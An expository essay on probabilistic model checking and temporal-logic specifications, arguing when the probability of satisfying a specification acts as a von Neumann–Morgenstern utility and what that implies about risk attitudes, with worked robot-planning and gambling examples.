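# The probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

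## Pass/fail requirements, satisfaction probabilities and expected utility

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system behaves as its designers require. In model checking, one common form of it, an engineer models the system mathematically and writes the requirement in a logical language, and a program determines whether the requirement holds in the model. Many systems involve chance, as when a radio link drops messages, a robot's wheels slip, or a protocol flips coins to break ties. For these, probabilistic model checking computes the probability that the system's behaviour meets the requirement. The requirement is still pass/fail, since each complete history of the system either meets it or does not, and a design's score is the total probability of the histories that do.

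In decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences among gambles behaves as if it assigned a numerical utility to every outcome and chose the gamble with the highest expected, or average, utility. A satisfaction probability is such an average, with utility 1 for each history that passes and 0 for each that fails. An engineer who picks the design with the highest satisfaction probability therefore chooses as an expected-utility maximiser with this unusual utility function would. Whether anyone has reason to hold such preferences is a question for decision theory as much as for engineering.

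Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the score back to the 1980s, when researchers found it hard to prove randomised algorithms correct, especially in concurrent programs. Engineers have since applied the technique to network protocols, airbags and pacemakers. In recent years the emphasis has moved from checking designs to generating them.

Robot planning is a leading use today. A typical task is to find the behaviour most likely to inspect three sensors, in any order, without entering a forbidden area. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe planners of this kind running on mobile robots in offices and care homes, and on underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. Language models have brought new uses. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Arya, Mora and colleagues had language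 models write short rule lists to steer an agent, then checked with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, whether each list met its probability thresholds on a given map. The lists passed on about 90% of held-out grid-world maps, against at most 77% for the baseline methods. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies PRISM to a neural network's output, for instance to compute the probability that a molecule the network generates is chemically valid. In AI safety, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers pair a powerful system with a model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that certifies the system against both. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British government's research funding agency ARIA, seeks "quantitative guarantees of correctness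 and fail-safety" for control systems and for code that AI produces.

### Models, policies and runs

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses a small MDP as its running example. A system trying to perform a task moves from the start to a decision state, where it can choose a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the system in a failure state, where it can stop for good or reset and begin again.

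A run of such a model is a complete, possibly infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. Policies are also called strategies, schedulers or, in the tutorial, adversaries. The term "adversary" suits verification, where the open choices in an MDP often represent an uncontrolled environment. In planning, they represent the robot's own decisions.

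Once a policy fixes every choice, the probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities along it. If the system always picks the safe procedure, the probability that it fails once and then succeeds is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A single infinite run usually has probability zero. For example, the run in which the safe procedure fails forever has probability zero because 0.7ⁿ tends to zero as n grows. The theory therefore assigns probabilities to sets of runs, and the products for finite histories determine these uniquely. Decision theorists call the result a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and here the outcomes are runs. In a given model, choosing a policy means choosing a lottery.

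### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for describing properties of a single run. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the dock". The connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and if–then (→) combine propositions, and temporal operators specify when they hold. The examples below illustrate the main operators using the propositions *dock*, *hit* (the robot is striking a person) and *moving*.

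- X *moving* ("next") is true of a run if the robot is moving one step after the start.
- F *dock* ("eventually") is true if the robot is at the dock at some step, however late.
- G ¬*hit* ("always") is true if the robot strikes nobody at any step.
- ¬*hit* U *dock* ("until") is true if the robot reaches the dock at some step and strikes nobody before then. Collisions after docking make no difference to it.

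Operators also nest, and their order matters. G F *kitchen* is true of a run in which the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever, and F G *dock* is true of one in which it eventually settles at the dock for good. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a formula for an office robot that ends in ¬G *epoxy*, and explain it as telling the robot to avoid the epoxy floor. But ¬G *epoxy* excludes only runs that the robot spends entirely on epoxy. The formula for avoiding the floor is G ¬*epoxy*. If specialists can make this mistake in a textbook example, there is reason to be wary of automatic translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking what language-model agents do, reports that language models translating English into temporal logic mostly produce well-formed formulas,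 but often with the wrong meaning.

Plain LTL has no clock, but a model with one step per minute can stand in for one. F≤10 *dock* then abbreviates "at the dock now, or after one step, or after two", and so on up to ten. Take a robot that must reach a dock within 10 minutes and must never hit a person. Its specification is

φ = F≤10 *dock* ∧ G ¬*hit*.

A run either satisfies φ or violates it. Docking in the eleventh minute, never docking, and knocking someone over on the way are all violations.

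### From a formula to a number

P(φ) is the probability that a run satisfies φ under a given policy. A designer who can choose the policy would naturally aim for the highest value of P(φ) that any policy can reach, which Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) call the optimal satisfaction probability in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*.

To find it, a model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and stores only what is needed to decide whether the run satisfies the formula. For the dock specification, the automaton has to track whether the robot has docked, how many minutes remain if it has not, and whether the run has failed through a collision or a missed deadline. The checker then builds the product of the model and the automaton, a larger MDP in which each state pairs a state of the robot with a state of the automaton. Satisfying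 the formula now amounts to reaching a region of the product where the policy can keep the run forever while the automaton continues to accept it. For φ, that means any region in which the robot has docked on time and can avoid collisions from then on.

What remains is a reachability problem. Let x(s) be the best achievable probability of reaching the target region from state s. It equals 1 on the target and 0 wherever the target is out of reach, and in every other state it satisfies

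x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. One standard method starts with 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop rising appreciably. Recording the maximising actions along the way yields an optimal policy.

In the task model of Forejt and colleagues, the best policy depends on the formula. On the formula "eventually succeed", repeating the safe procedure until it succeeds ties with repeating the risky procedure and resetting after each failure, since both succeed with probability 1. With only two steps, enough for a single attempt, the risky procedure is better, at 0.5 against 0.3. With four steps, the best plan is to try the safe procedure first and, if that fails, the risky one, which gives 0.3 + 0.7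 × 0.5 = 0.65. Two safe attempts give 0.51, and starting with the risky procedure gives 0.5, because a reset uses up the time for another attempt. The best policy for the four-step formula therefore depends on how much time is left, which the product's state records.

A specification can also rule out the route that works best. In an example from Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, a household robot must carry a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them and without passing through the bedroom. An obstacle narrows the direct entrance, so the robot gets through safely with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. No policy can satisfy the specification with probability above 0.6, although a detour through the bedroom would always deliver the dishes intact.

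The amount of computation depends mostly on the formula. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but formulas are usually short, and the remaining work is polynomial in the size of the product. A more serious limit is that the computed probability applies only to the model. A physical robot moves through continuous space, so an engineer must first approximate its motion with finitely many states. Gracia and Lahijanian use approximations with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, so the result is an interval. A wide interval may be useless. For example, they do not consider a car ready for deployment if its safety probability is known only to lie between 0.90 and 1.0. When no model is available, a system can use trial and error on the product to look for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, as in the algorithm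 Shao develops in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025).

### A query and a requirement

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) includes probabilities in its formulas. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* distinguishes the query P=? [φ], which returns a probability, from the requirement P≥0.8 [φ], which returns true or false. In an MDP, the query must be either Pmax=?, for the highest probability over all policies, or Pmin=?, for the lowest. The requirement is true only if every policy meets the bound. To find out whether at least one policy meets it, a user has to check ¬P<0.8 [φ], which is true when not all policies fall below 0.8.

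A probability query and a pass/fail requirement use the same calculation, but the requirement doesn't record how far the probability is from the threshold. Arya and colleagues describe a rule list for an agent that must visit several goals in order. On a new map, its worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third was 0.793, below the threshold of 0.8, so the system set the list aside and had a language model write another, which passed with 0.822. The two probabilities differ by only 0.029, yet one fails and the other passes, while 0.822 and 0.99 would both pass. Varying the threshold keeps more information. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* plots, for every threshold θ between 0 and 1, the fraction of test inputs on which the network satisfies its specification with probability at least θ.

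Requirements can also be nested, but a query such as P=? [φ] can only be the outermost operator. One PCTL formula in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues is true if, whenever a system is down, it reaches with probability 1 a state from which it has more than a 0.99 chance of staying up for 100 time units. Unlike an LTL formula, P≥0.8 [φ] cannot be satisfied or violated by a single run, because it concerns the probability distribution over all the runs that may follow from a state. It is a condition on lotteries, which is why thresholds can conflict with the axioms that follow.

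### Preferences among lotteries

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences among gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Their result, the vNM theorem, starts from four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states them for an agent that compares lotteries over histories, so they carry over easily to runs. Let A, B and C be lotteries, and let pA + (1−p)B be the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

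1. Completeness: for any A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.

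Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to have no view at all, and some theorists drop the axiom for that reason. Independence has historically drawn the most suspicion. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins weighted the same way. One yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only in what heads brings. Continuity requires that if a person likes apples best and chocolate least, some weighting makes a coin that gives an apple or chocolate exactly as good as a sure banana.

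Preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that A is at least as good as B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B. Bowling and colleagues state this theorem for histories of finite length, but it holds for any set of outcomes as long as each lottery has finitely many possible ones. A vNM utility is derived from an agent's preferences. It represents how the agent ranks lotteries and need not measure pleasure, money or anything else the agent feels or counts. An engineer who instead starts with a score and maximises it in effect adopts whatever preferences the score encodes.

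The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that another function v represents the same preferences by its expected value if and only if v = a·u + b for some a > 0 and some b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing in their zero and in the size of a degree. Suppose an agent's utilities for a worst, a middling and a best outcome are 0, 0.4 and 1. Multiplying by 50 and adding 10 gives 10, 30 and 60, which represent the same preferences. The middling outcome is still 40% of the way from worst to best, which means that the agent is indifferent between getting it for sure and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. The claim that the best outcome is "two and a half times as good" as the middling one has no such meaning, since the ratio on the second scale is 2. Squaring the original utilities moves the middling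 one to 0.16 and so represents a different agent, who would prefer a lottery between the best and worst outcomes whenever the chance of the best exceeded 0.16.

Risk attitude describes how an agent compares a sure amount of some quantity with a gamble that has the same average. A risk-averse agent prefers the sure amount, a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Risk attitude is relative to the quantity, so the same agent can be risk-averse about one quantity and risk-neutral about another. For example, a courier who prefers a certain 30-minute journey to an even chance of 20 or 40 minutes is risk-averse about travel time, but may still be risk-neutral about money and indifferent between a sure £50 and a coin toss for £100 or nothing.

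For an agent who obeys the axioms, the shape of u as a function of a quantity determines the agent's attitude to risk in that quantity. Suppose the utility of money is its square root. A sure £50 then has a utility of about 7.07, while a coin toss for £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent takes the sure sum. If utility were linear in money, the agent would be indifferent. The same agent is risk-neutral about square roots of pounds, and every expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral about utility itself. Calling someone who maximises a satisfaction probability risk-neutral or risk-averse is therefore uninformative unless the speaker names the quantity.

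### Three policies for the dock

Suppose the designers of the earlier robot, which must reach a dock within 10 minutes and never hit a person, can choose among three policies, called Careful, Fast and Parked. Under Careful, the robot drives slowly. It docks on time with probability 0.95, and otherwise arrives one minute late without hitting anyone. Under Fast, it docks on time with probability 0.96, and otherwise hits someone. Parked keeps the robot at its starting place.

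| Policy | On time, no collision | One minute late, no collision | Hits someone | Never moves | P(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is a lottery over four kinds of run, and only the first kind satisfies φ. The query for the highest satisfaction probability among these three policies returns 0.96, which Fast attains. The requirement P(φ) ≥ 0.95 holds under Fast and Careful but fails under Parked. Ranked by satisfaction probability, Fast is first, Careful second and Parked last.

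## When only passing and failing matter

The ranking of Fast over Careful is right for a designer who cares only whether the robot satisfies φ. Such a designer has two-class preferences, which means they are indifferent among all satisfying runs, indifferent among all violating runs, and prefer any satisfying run to any violating one. Some tasks come close to fitting these preferences. A program that must print a valid proof has either printed one or not. If a customer pays in full for a part that passes inspection and nothing otherwise, the payment gives the supplier no reason to care how the part passes.

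With these preferences, P(φ) is exactly the designer's expected utility. Some authors build this into a definition. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of telling a learning agent what to aim for. They treat an LTL formula φ as a function of runs, with φ(ξ) = 1 if the run ξ satisfies the formula and φ(ξ) = 0 if it does not, and they score a policy π by

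J(π) = E[φ(ξ)],

the average of φ over the runs that π generates. Putting an arbitrary real-valued function of runs in place of φ gives the general expected-utility objective. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, make the same identification for control engineering, and they add a practical reason to like the special case. Research on arbitrary utilities over histories has produced strong theorems about which kinds of policy are optimal, but little help in computing one. When the utility comes from a formula, the automaton construction described earlier makes the computation more tractable.

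A definition gives nobody a reason to maximise the average of φ. For a designer with two-class preferences, the vNM axioms do.

### The proof for finitely many runs

Suppose for now that each policy can produce only finitely many runs. Pick any satisfying run and call it *pass*, and pick any violating run and call it *fail*.

1. Swap each run for *pass* or *fail*. By independence, if two runs are equally good, one can take the other's place inside a lottery without making the lottery better or worse. The designer is indifferent between arriving a minute late and *fail*, so the late run in Careful can become *fail*. Transitivity allows any number of such swaps in a row.
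2. Add up the probabilities. Once every run has become *pass* or *fail*, the total probability of *pass* is P(φ). Each policy is therefore exactly as good as the lottery P(φ) *pass* + (1 − P(φ)) *fail*.
3. Show that a higher chance of *pass* is better. Careful now gives *pass* with probability 0.95 and Fast gives it with probability 0.96. The two lotteries share a 0.95 chance of *pass* and a 0.04 chance of *fail*. They differ only in the remaining 0.01, which brings *pass* under Fast and *fail* under Careful. Independence says that the shared part is irrelevant, so Fast is better because *pass* is better than *fail*. The same subtraction works for any two probabilities.
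4. Read off the utility. One policy is at least as good as another exactly when its P(φ) is at least as high. Let u be 1 on satisfying runs and 0 on violating runs. The expected value of u is P(φ), so u represents the preferences.

Any other vNM utility for these preferences has the form a·u + b with a > 0. For example, we can assign 0 to satisfying runs and −1 to violating runs, so maximising the chance of satisfaction and minimising the chance of violation select the same policies.

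Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the general versions of steps 1 and 3 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Independence itself is still open to dispute. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it with a case like the two coins in the previous section, except that the coin has already landed and nobody has revealed the result. The choice makes a difference only if the coin landed on one particular side, so it seems reasonable to choose as though it had.

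The proof never uses continuity. The general theorem uses it to place intermediate outcomes on a scale, like the outcome with utility 0.4 in the previous section, but with two classes there are no intermediate outcomes. Continuity then follows from the ranking. If three lotteries have satisfaction probabilities a ≥ b ≥ c, with a > c, then a mixture with weight (b − c)/(a − c) on the best and the remaining weight on the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, Careful is as good as a lottery that runs Fast with probability 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99, and Parked otherwise.

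Completeness for lotteries also follows, because every lottery reduces to a number and any two numbers can be compared. So a designer who already has two-class preferences among runs needs to accept only transitivity and independence. This makes the case for the encoding stronger than the case for expected utility in general. Some people reject completeness because they find some outcomes incomparable, or continuity because they find some infinitely worse than others. Here neither axiom is an extra assumption, so they would have to object to dividing runs into two classes.

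### Infinitely many runs

Most policies in an MDP can produce infinitely many runs, often with probability zero each. That raises the question whether P(φ) exists at all.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, build the probabilities from cylinder sets. A cylinder set contains every run that begins with a given finite history, and it has that history's probability. The measurable sets are those that one can form from cylinder sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and the probabilities of the cylinder sets determine theirs. The average E[φ(ξ)] is defined only if the set of runs that satisfy φ is measurable.

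The set of runs that satisfy an LTL formula is always measurable, a result that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis credit to work by Vardi in 1985. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) includes a proof for "until". For ¬*hit* U *dock*, only countably many finite histories end at the dock with no collision before then. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it begins with one of these histories, so the satisfying runs form a countable union of cylinder sets. F *dock* works the same way without the condition on collisions, and G ¬*hit* is the complement of F *hit*. A run satisfies G F *kitchen* if, for every n, it visits the kitchen at some step after n, which gives a countable intersection of countable unions. Nested formulas add more of these set operations.

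In the task model from the previous section, the run in which the safe procedure fails forever violates "eventually succeed". Because that run has probability zero, repeating the safe procedure has the same expected utility as a policy that cannot fail.

Not every set of runs has a probability. Tkachev and colleagues match infinite sequences of labels one-to-one with the numbers between 0 and 1, then choose a set of numbers too irregular to build up from intervals. The matching set of sequences is not measurable. If a designer divides runs into good and bad arbitrarily, there may therefore be no satisfaction probability to maximise. This problem doesn't arise when an LTL formula defines the good runs, because the set of runs that satisfy it is always measurable.

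The swapping argument also needs repair, because swapping infinitely many runs one at a time never finishes, and swapping a run that has probability zero changes nothing. Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, point out that when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes, preferences can obey all four axioms and still depart from expected utility.

A designer with two-class preferences among runs can satisfy independence and continuity without ranking policies by P(φ). Suppose the designer scores each policy by P(φ) plus 0.1 times the total probability of runs that individually have probability zero. A mixture's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores, so the preferences satisfy both axioms. But the designer would choose a policy that flips coins forever and passes with probability 0.9, for a score of 1.0, over a policy that has only two possible runs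 and passes with probability 0.95, for a score of 0.95.

Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that hold exactly when preferences maximise expected utility over such lotteries as well. The one that matters here, which Spinu and Wakker restate, is a weak form of dominance. A lottery that is certain to bring something at least as good as y is itself at least as good as y, and a lottery that is certain to bring something no better than y is itself no better than y. The coin-flipping designer breaks this rule, because a lottery that is certain to pass but spreads its probability over infinitely many runs would score 1.1, while every satisfying run scores 1.

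The proof splits a policy's lottery into its distribution given that the run satisfies φ and its distribution given that the run violates φ. The first is certain to yield a run as good as *pass*, so by this axiom it is itself exactly as good as *pass*. Likewise, the second is exactly as good as *fail*. Independence lets *pass* and *fail* replace the two distributions, which leaves P(φ) *pass* + (1 − P(φ)) *fail* as before. Fishburn's other added axiom deals with unbounded utilities, and preferences with only two levels satisfy it automatically.

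### Which utilities agree with the probability of success

The proof starts from two-class preferences and arrives at P(φ). Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, went in the opposite direction and asked when a planner that maximises the probability of achieving its goal is also maximising expected utility. In their setting a plan fixes a probability distribution over chronicles, which are complete histories of the world, and the plan succeeds if the goal G holds when it ends. They looked for utility functions such that, for any two plans,

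P(G | plan 1) > P(G | plan 2) implies EU(plan 1) > EU(plan 2),

where EU is expected utility. The answer, which they credit to their own paper of 1990, is that only step functions qualify. Utility must have one constant value on all chronicles in which the goal fails and a higher constant value on all those in which it holds.

The 1998 paper does not repeat the proof, but simple gambles show why the result holds. Suppose a planner assigns utilities of 1 and 0.9 to two satisfying runs and 0 to a violating run. Choosing the 0.9 run for sure always achieves the goal. A gamble with a 95% chance of the better run and a 5% chance of the violating run achieves it less often but has a higher expected utility, 0.95. Any difference in utility between two satisfying runs leads to a reversal of this kind if the risk of failure is small enough. Differences among violating runs also lead to reversals.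 If two violating runs have utilities 0.1 and 0, the 0.1 run for sure has a higher expected utility than a gamble with a 5% chance of a satisfying run worth 1 and a 95% chance of the 0 run, although only the gamble can achieve the goal.

The result requires the designer to rank any two plans by P(φ). A designer can agree with that ranking on a few plans and still have quite different preferences. If docking on time has utility 1, arriving late 0.1, never moving 0.05 and hitting someone 0, then Fast, Careful and Parked have expected utilities of 0.96, 0.955 and 0.05, the same order as P(φ) gives. If arriving late has utility 0.3 instead, Careful rises to 0.965 and overtakes Fast. So a designer who is content with the model checker's choice among three policies has given little evidence of having two-class preferences.

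The result depends only on dividing chronicles into two groups, not on when a goal must hold, so it also covers LTL specifications. One defect Haddawy and Hanks found in simple goals is that success depends only on the final state. LTL removes this defect because a formula can express a deadline, a condition to maintain, or something to avoid along the way. But ranking plans by their probability of satisfying a formula still cannot favour the one that uses fewer resources when two are equally likely to succeed, or give credit for achieving only some of several goals. Haddawy and Hanks went on to develop a richer goal model for such cases.

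They also explain why planners put up with these defects. A goal is easier to communicate than a utility function, and a planning algorithm can use it to determine which facts are relevant and when to stop. They call eliciting someone's preferences over all lotteries over all outcomes "a daunting task". They surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996, and 55 used the simple goal model. For two-class preferences, the designer only has to specify which runs pass.

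### What stating a goal commits someone to

An engineer who writes down φ has stated a goal but may not have two-class preferences. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, reject the two-outcome reading of goals, though they treat it as the most direct account of having one. Their main objection is that a decision about one goal usually affects other things the agent cares about. They imagine a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it gets them differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel, and many are worse than outcomes in which it goes without. The two-outcome reading also covers only one goal at a time, so it gives no way to trade one goal against another.

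On their account, a goal expresses a preference with all else equal. A condition is a goal if an outcome that meets it is always at least as good as the outcome that differs only in failing to meet it. What "all else" includes depends on how one describes the outcomes. If someone likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise, then wearing a raincoat is not a goal for them on the natural description. But "if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat" can be one.

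The dock specification can be treated as two such goals, docking on time and hitting nobody. A run in which the robot arrives late without hitting anyone meets one goal, and so does a run in which it knocks someone over and then docks on time. The goals alone do not rank these two runs, whereas two-class preferences for φ make them equal. Those preferences respect both goals, since docking on time is better if there is no collision and makes no difference if there is one. But so do preferences on which a collision is a thousand times worse than lateness. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals leave the ranking of outcomes incomplete, and that a unique choice also requires knowing how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another. Maximising P(φ) ranks all failing runs equally, whether or not the designer considered how they compare.

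They allow that two values may nearly suffice in a few situations. In chess, for example, a player can sensibly evaluate a position by the probability of winning from it, a proposal they attribute to Good (1962). But they note that even in chess, draws are possible and some games matter more than others within a match or tournament.

### The ranking and the number

For someone with two-class preferences, stochastic dominance is enough to justify ranking policies by P(φ), without assuming independence. Under stochastic dominance, lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if, for every outcome, A gives at least as high a chance as B of doing at least that well, and A is better if any of those chances is also higher. With two classes, the only one of these chances that can differ between policies is the chance of passing, P(φ), so policies with equal P(φ) are equally good and a policy with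 a higher P(φ) is better.

This matters because many theorists who reject independence still accept dominance. The standard case against independence is the Allais paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices. But the conflict needs three levels of outcome. Someone who cared only about getting at least $1 million would take the higher chance each time, choosing 11% over 10% and 100% over 99%.

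Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits the Allais choices. It gives each agent a risk function r, which never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. This function determines how much weight the agent puts on the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. When failing has utility 0 and passing has utility 1, the risk-weighted expected utility is r(P(φ)). If r(p) = p², for example, Fast scores about 0.922 and Careful about 0.903, so Fast still ranks higher. Because r never decreases, no risk function can reverse the ranking, though one with a flat stretch could produce ties.

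Maurice Allais's own proposal can reverse the ranking by probability of passing. He added to expected utility a term for the spread of possible utilities. If passing has utility 1, failing has utility 0, and the term subtracts half the standard deviation, a policy with a 10% chance of passing scores 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. Certain failure scores 0, so it ranks higher. That seems a better reason to doubt this version of the theory than to doubt the ranking by probability.

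Ranking policies by P(φ) requires weaker assumptions than using P(φ) to measure how much better one policy is than another. An agent who scores policies by p², where p = P(φ), ranks them exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does but disagrees about the size of the improvements. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 and going from 0.89 to 0.99 both add 0.1 to P(φ), but they add 0.11 and 0.188 to its square. This doesn't affect any choice between pass/fail lotteries, but it matters when the designer has to weigh the requirement against a cost. Suppose satisfying φ is worth £10,000 to a designer whose utility is linear in money. An expected-utility maximiser would pay up to £1,000 for either improvement, while a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² would pay up to £1,100 for the first and £1,880 for the second. Using P(φ) to measure benefit therefore requires independence, applied to lotteries over runs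 and costs together, and the assumption that satisfying φ is worth the same however much the designer has spent.

The same goes for combining requirements. Let φ and ψ be worth one unit of utility each and two together. One policy satisfies both with probability 0.5 and otherwise neither, and a second always satisfies exactly one. P(φ) + P(ψ) is 1 under both policies, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them. The agent with r(p) = p² values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

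Adding the probability of satisfying one user's requirement to the probability of satisfying another's also assumes that passing matters equally to both. The users' preferences among lotteries can't show that it does. The vNM theorem fixes neither the zero nor the unit of a person's utility, so scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 is a convention.

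## What the pass/fail cut implies about risk

A designer who maximises P(φ) may look cautious in one situation and reckless in another. Risk attitude is always relative to some quantity that comes in amounts, but a specification is either satisfied or not, with no sure outcome in between. A utility with only two values has no curvature, because a straight line fits any two points. Two expected-utility maximisers who care only about passing therefore can't differ in their attitude to risk. Experimenters rely on this when they pay participants in chances of a fixed prize instead of in money.

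Most formulas, though, sort runs into passes and failures by a quantity, such as minutes of delay, people hurt or money left. The utility behind P(φ) is a step function of that quantity, higher on the passing side of a cut-off than on the failing side. A step utility implies an attitude to risk, and that attitude changes at the cut-off.

### Either side of the cut-off

Suppose a robot can choose between a route that always takes 15 minutes and one that takes 5 or 25 minutes with equal probability. Both average 15 minutes, but which one is more likely to satisfy the specification depends on the deadline.

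| Deadline | Always 15 minutes | 5 or 25 minutes, equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0.5 |

Given the same routes, someone who maximises the chance of meeting the deadline takes the riskier route when the deadline is 10 minutes and the safer one when it is 20.

A step utility is 1 when a quantity reaches a cut-off c and 0 otherwise. If a gamble's average m is below c, getting m for sure has utility 0, while the gamble's expected utility is its probability of reaching c, which is at least 0. If m is at least c, getting m for sure has utility 1, and no gamble can have a higher expected utility. So a step utility is risk-seeking when the average is below the cut-off and risk-averse when the average reaches it. The preference is strict if the gamble has a positive probability of ending on the other side of the cut-off from its average, and otherwise the two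 options tie.

The pass/fail cut implies extreme attitudes to risk on both sides. With a 20-minute deadline, a sure 19 minutes is better than a 99% chance of 1 minute and a 1% chance of 21, because no amount of time saved makes up for even a small risk of being late. When the sure outcome is a failure, any gamble with some chance of passing is better, however bad its other outcomes are.

Because P(φ) treats all violations alike, it can favour a policy that injures many more people on average. Suppose φ requires that nobody is ever injured. One policy injures exactly one person for certain, and another has an even chance of injuring nobody or a hundred people. The requirement holds with probability 0 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, so P(φ) favours the second, which injures fifty people on average. It would still favour the second if the chance of injuring nobody were 1% and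 the chance of injuring a hundred people were 99%.

The specification "no injuries ever" can also fail to distinguish a safer robot from a more dangerous one if both run forever. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone in each hour, independently of other hours. Its chance of causing no injury in n hours is 0.999999ⁿ, which tends to zero, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0. A robot with a one-in-ten chance each hour also scores 0. Limiting the specification to ten years distinguishes them, since the safer robot has about a 92% chance of injuring nobody and the other has practically none.

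### Gambling to reach a target

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out what a step utility implies for a gambler, and Siegrist explains their results in *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose the gambler has 8 units of money and wants 16. Each bet wins the amount staked with probability 0.45 and loses it otherwise, and the gambler plays until reaching 16 or going broke.

Staking all 8 units at once succeeds with probability 0.45. Betting one unit at a time succeeds with probability

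((q/p)⁸ − 1) / ((q/p)¹⁶ − 1) ≈ 0.167,

where p = 0.45 and q = 0.55. The average final fortune is 16 times the chance of success, so it is 7.2 for the all-in bet and about 2.7 for unit bets. Both are below the 8 units already in hand. A gambler who is risk-neutral about money would not bet at all, but for someone who cares only about reaching 16, keeping the 8 units is certain failure.

The all-in bet is the best available because the odds are against the gambler. The gambler loses 0.1 on average for every unit staked, so the average final fortune is 8 minus a tenth of the average total staked. The average final fortune is also 16 times the chance of success, so the gambler maximises that chance by staking as little as possible in total. Going from 8 to either 0 or 16 requires staking at least 8 in total, and the all-in bet stakes exactly 8. Unit bets take about 53 rounds on average, so the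 gambler stakes about 53 in total.

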